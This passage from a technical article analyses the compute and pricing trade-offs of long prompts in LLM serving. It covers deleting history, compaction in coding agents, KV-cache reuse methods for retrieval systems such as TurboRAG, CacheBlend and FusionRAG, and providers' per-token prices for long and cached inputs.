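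Deleting old material from the middle of a prompt can also take a lot of compute. Suppose the agent's software removes a 10,000-token file that starts at position 30,000 of the final prompt. The server has to process the 78,000 tokens after it again, which takes about 25 quadrillion FLOPs. The shorter prompt saves 0.026 trillion FLOPs per new token, so the deletion reduces total compute only after about 950,000 new tokens, or 475 calls.

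### Compaction

Many agents eventually replace their history with a summary, a step called compaction. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this by default before the prompt reaches 272,000 tokens, although the GPT-5.6 models accept 1.05 million. Anthropic's Claude Code gives the Claude 5 models a context of one million tokens by default.

Suppose the agent above compacts after its fiftieth call, keeping the first 20,000 tokens unchanged and replacing the other 98,000 with a 5,000-token summary. The model first writes the summary with the whole history in its cache, which takes about 2.3 quadrillion FLOPs. The summary's keys and values then depend on the history that the agent is about to discard, so the server has to recompute them by running prefill on the summary directly after the first 20,000 tokens. This takes another 1.0 quadrillion FLOPs, or 4.3 quadrillion if the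 server no longer has those 20,000 tokens cached.

Each later token attends to 93,000 fewer tokens, so the agent recovers these FLOPs after about seven calls. Recovering the time would take more than 100 calls, because for one user on two H100s, writing the summary takes at least 66 seconds and a later call with 200 output tokens becomes only about 0.6 seconds faster. Compaction also frees 15 gigabytes of cache and keeps the prompt within the model's limit, which may be reason enough to do it.

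Epoch AI suggests that the choice will matter more if context limits grow to many millions of tokens. If serving costs rise linearly with context length, agents could keep more of their history in the prompt. If costs rise with the square of context length, it may be better to compact the history aggressively and use external storage.

### Reusing passages in any order

Systems that answer questions from search results rarely benefit from prefix caching. An ordinary prefix cache can reuse a passage only if everything before it is also the same. These systems put several retrieved passages into each prompt, and ten passages can appear in 3.6 million different orders.

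These systems spend most of their time on prefill. In Musique, a set of questions that each require several facts, the prompts average 17,000 tokens and the answers have fewer than five, so prefill takes about 96 percent of the time (Wang, Xie and colleagues, *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache*).

*TurboRAG* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this work by running prefill on each passage separately, in advance. When a question arrives, the system joins the stored caches, and the model processes only the question. This cuts the time to the first token by a factor of 8.6 on average. Lu and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning for this method, the model is about as accurate as an ordinary system.

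The drawback, as with the independent chunks described earlier, is that no passage can draw on another. Wang and colleagues found that joining caches lowered F1, a measure of how closely answers match the correct ones, by up to 55 percent on Musique. Musique is an especially hard test because its answers combine facts from different passages. Fine-tuning may also explain why Lu and colleagues saw so little loss.

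Recomputing some of the tokens repairs part of the damage. CacheBlend picks the tokens whose stored keys and values in the second layer differ most from what a full prefill would give. On two other question sets, Qwen2.5-7B with 15 percent of tokens recomputed still did only about as well as the 3-billion-parameter version with full prefill. Wang and colleagues found that CacheBlend tends to pick the beginnings of passages, where the missing context causes the largest differences, rather than the words that matter for the question.

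Their own method, FusionRAG, changes both the stored caches and the selection:

1. In advance, the system finds the passages most similar to each passage, because a search is likely to retrieve them together.
2. It processes the passage with those neighbours in front of it, and stores only the passage's own keys and values. These now contain some of the context that would otherwise be missing.
3. When a question arrives, the system compares the question's queries with the stored keys in the last layer and selects the 15 percent of tokens with the highest scores.
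4. The model recomputes those tokens and processes the question, using stored keys and values for everything else.

With 27,000-token contexts, the first token arrived 2.66 to 9.39 times sooner than with full prefill. Recomputing 15 percent of the tokens should reduce FLOPs by a factor of at most 6.7, so the largest speedups probably also reflect software differences.

Loading the caches can take longer than the computation. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the cache for 27,000 tokens takes up about 1.4 gigabytes. A shared network connection of 100 megabytes per second would take 14 seconds to deliver it, while the model's processing takes about two. FusionRAG loads caches in the background while the chip serves other requests, which keeps the chip busy but doesn't shorten the user's wait.

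At the measured 0.218 seconds per passage, caching REFRAG's 400 million passages would take nearly three years on the same setup and fill about five million gigabytes. Storing caches therefore makes sense mainly for popular passages. Joined caches also keep every token, so unlike REFRAG's stored vectors, they don't speed up decoding or free memory on the chip.

### Prices for long prompts

OpenAI charges twice as much per input token, cached or not, and 1.5 times as much per output token when a request to a GPT-5.6 model has more than 272,000 input tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens below that threshold, and $4 and $18 above it. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory, gives the same rule for OpenAI's newer model and adds that the higher rates apply to the whole request.

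Anthropic charges the same rate per token at every length. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a 900,000-token request costs as much per token as a 9,000-token one. The company also used to have a surcharge, which doubled the input price of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 above 200,000 input tokens. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in March that Anthropic had dropped the surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

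Under a flat price per token, a customer gets none of the squared saving. If each token costs p, compressing a prompt of n tokens by a factor of r reduces the input charge from pn to pn/r, so the charge falls by a factor of r at any length. For the uncached 100,000-token report with r = 4, the charge falls by a factor of 4, while prefill FLOPs in the 70-billion-parameter model fall by a factor of 6.3. The provider's work per billed token drops from 0.27 to 0.17 trillion FLOPs, and the provider keeps the difference. Claude Sonnet 5's response times suggest that its compute grows almost linearly with prompt length, in which case there is little squared saving to pass on.

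Because of OpenAI's price threshold, shortening a prompt can reduce the charge by a larger factor than the wait. Cutting an uncached prompt for Terra from 800,000 tokens to 200,000 reduces the input charge from $3.20 to $0.40, a factor of 8, while Epoch AI's fits predict a wait only 4.9 times shorter. Cutting it again to 50,000 tokens reduces the charge by only a factor of 4.

Near the threshold, a small cut can more than halve the input charge. By TrustList's account of the rule, 280,000 uncached input tokens cost $4.48 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and 270,000 cost $2.16. That cut removes less than 4 percent of the text, and in the 70-billion-parameter model it would save about 6 percent of the FLOPs.

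### Prices for cached prompts

Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store tokens in the cache for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. Reading them back costs a tenth of the normal price on most models. The five-minute option therefore pays for itself after one reuse.

Epoch AI calculates the price of a request to Claude Opus 5 with 100,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new ones and 1,000 output tokens. The cached input costs $0.05, the new input $0.006 and the output $0.025, for a total of $0.081. These prices match Anthropic's August rate card, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). Compressing the cached input fourfold would save $0.0375, or 46 percent. Without caching, the same request would cost $0.53, and the same compression would save $0.375, ten times as much.

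The 46 percent figure excludes the cost of making and storing the shorter version. The table includes the storage cost and repeats the example for three newer models, using prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2* and from *Flagship models*, a later version of OpenAI's price list. The figures for Fable 5.2 assume Anthropic's usual 1.25-fold charge for storing tokens.

| Model | Cached input | Whole request | Saved with r = 4 | Requests needed to recover the storage charge |
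|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.05 | $0.081 | 46% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.02 | $0.045 | 33% | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.04 | $0.090 | 33% | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.02 | $0.070 | 21% | 17 |

If Opus 5 had to write the 25,000-token version itself, the output would cost another $0.63, and breaking even would take about 22 requests instead of 4. Cached input has become cheaper relative to everything else in the newer models, so compression saves less.

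Cheaper caching also makes it harder to justify rewriting the prompt for each question. The rewritten text is billed at the full input price, so for rewriting to save money, r has to exceed the ratio of the full price to the cached price. That ratio is 10 for Opus 5, 20 for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and 40 for Fable 5.2.

At Opus 5.5 prices, the input for the fifty-call agent costs $13.80 without caching, or $3.45 if a tool recompresses the whole prompt for each call. Caching alone reduces it to $1.26, and also compressing each new piece once reduces it to $0.31. Caching cuts the bill by a factor of 11 but the FLOPs by a factor of 24, because the customer pays for every cached token again on each call. These repeated reads make up more than half of the $1.26.

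Compacting the agent's history after the fiftieth call would cost about 15 cents, two thirds of it for writing the summary. Each later call would cost 1.9 cents less, so the savings would cover this cost after eight calls.

One output token from Opus 5.5 costs as much as 100 cached input tokens. Removing 75,000 cached tokens from a request therefore saves no money if the answer grows by 750 tokens. With Fable 5.2, 375 extra output tokens cancel the saving.
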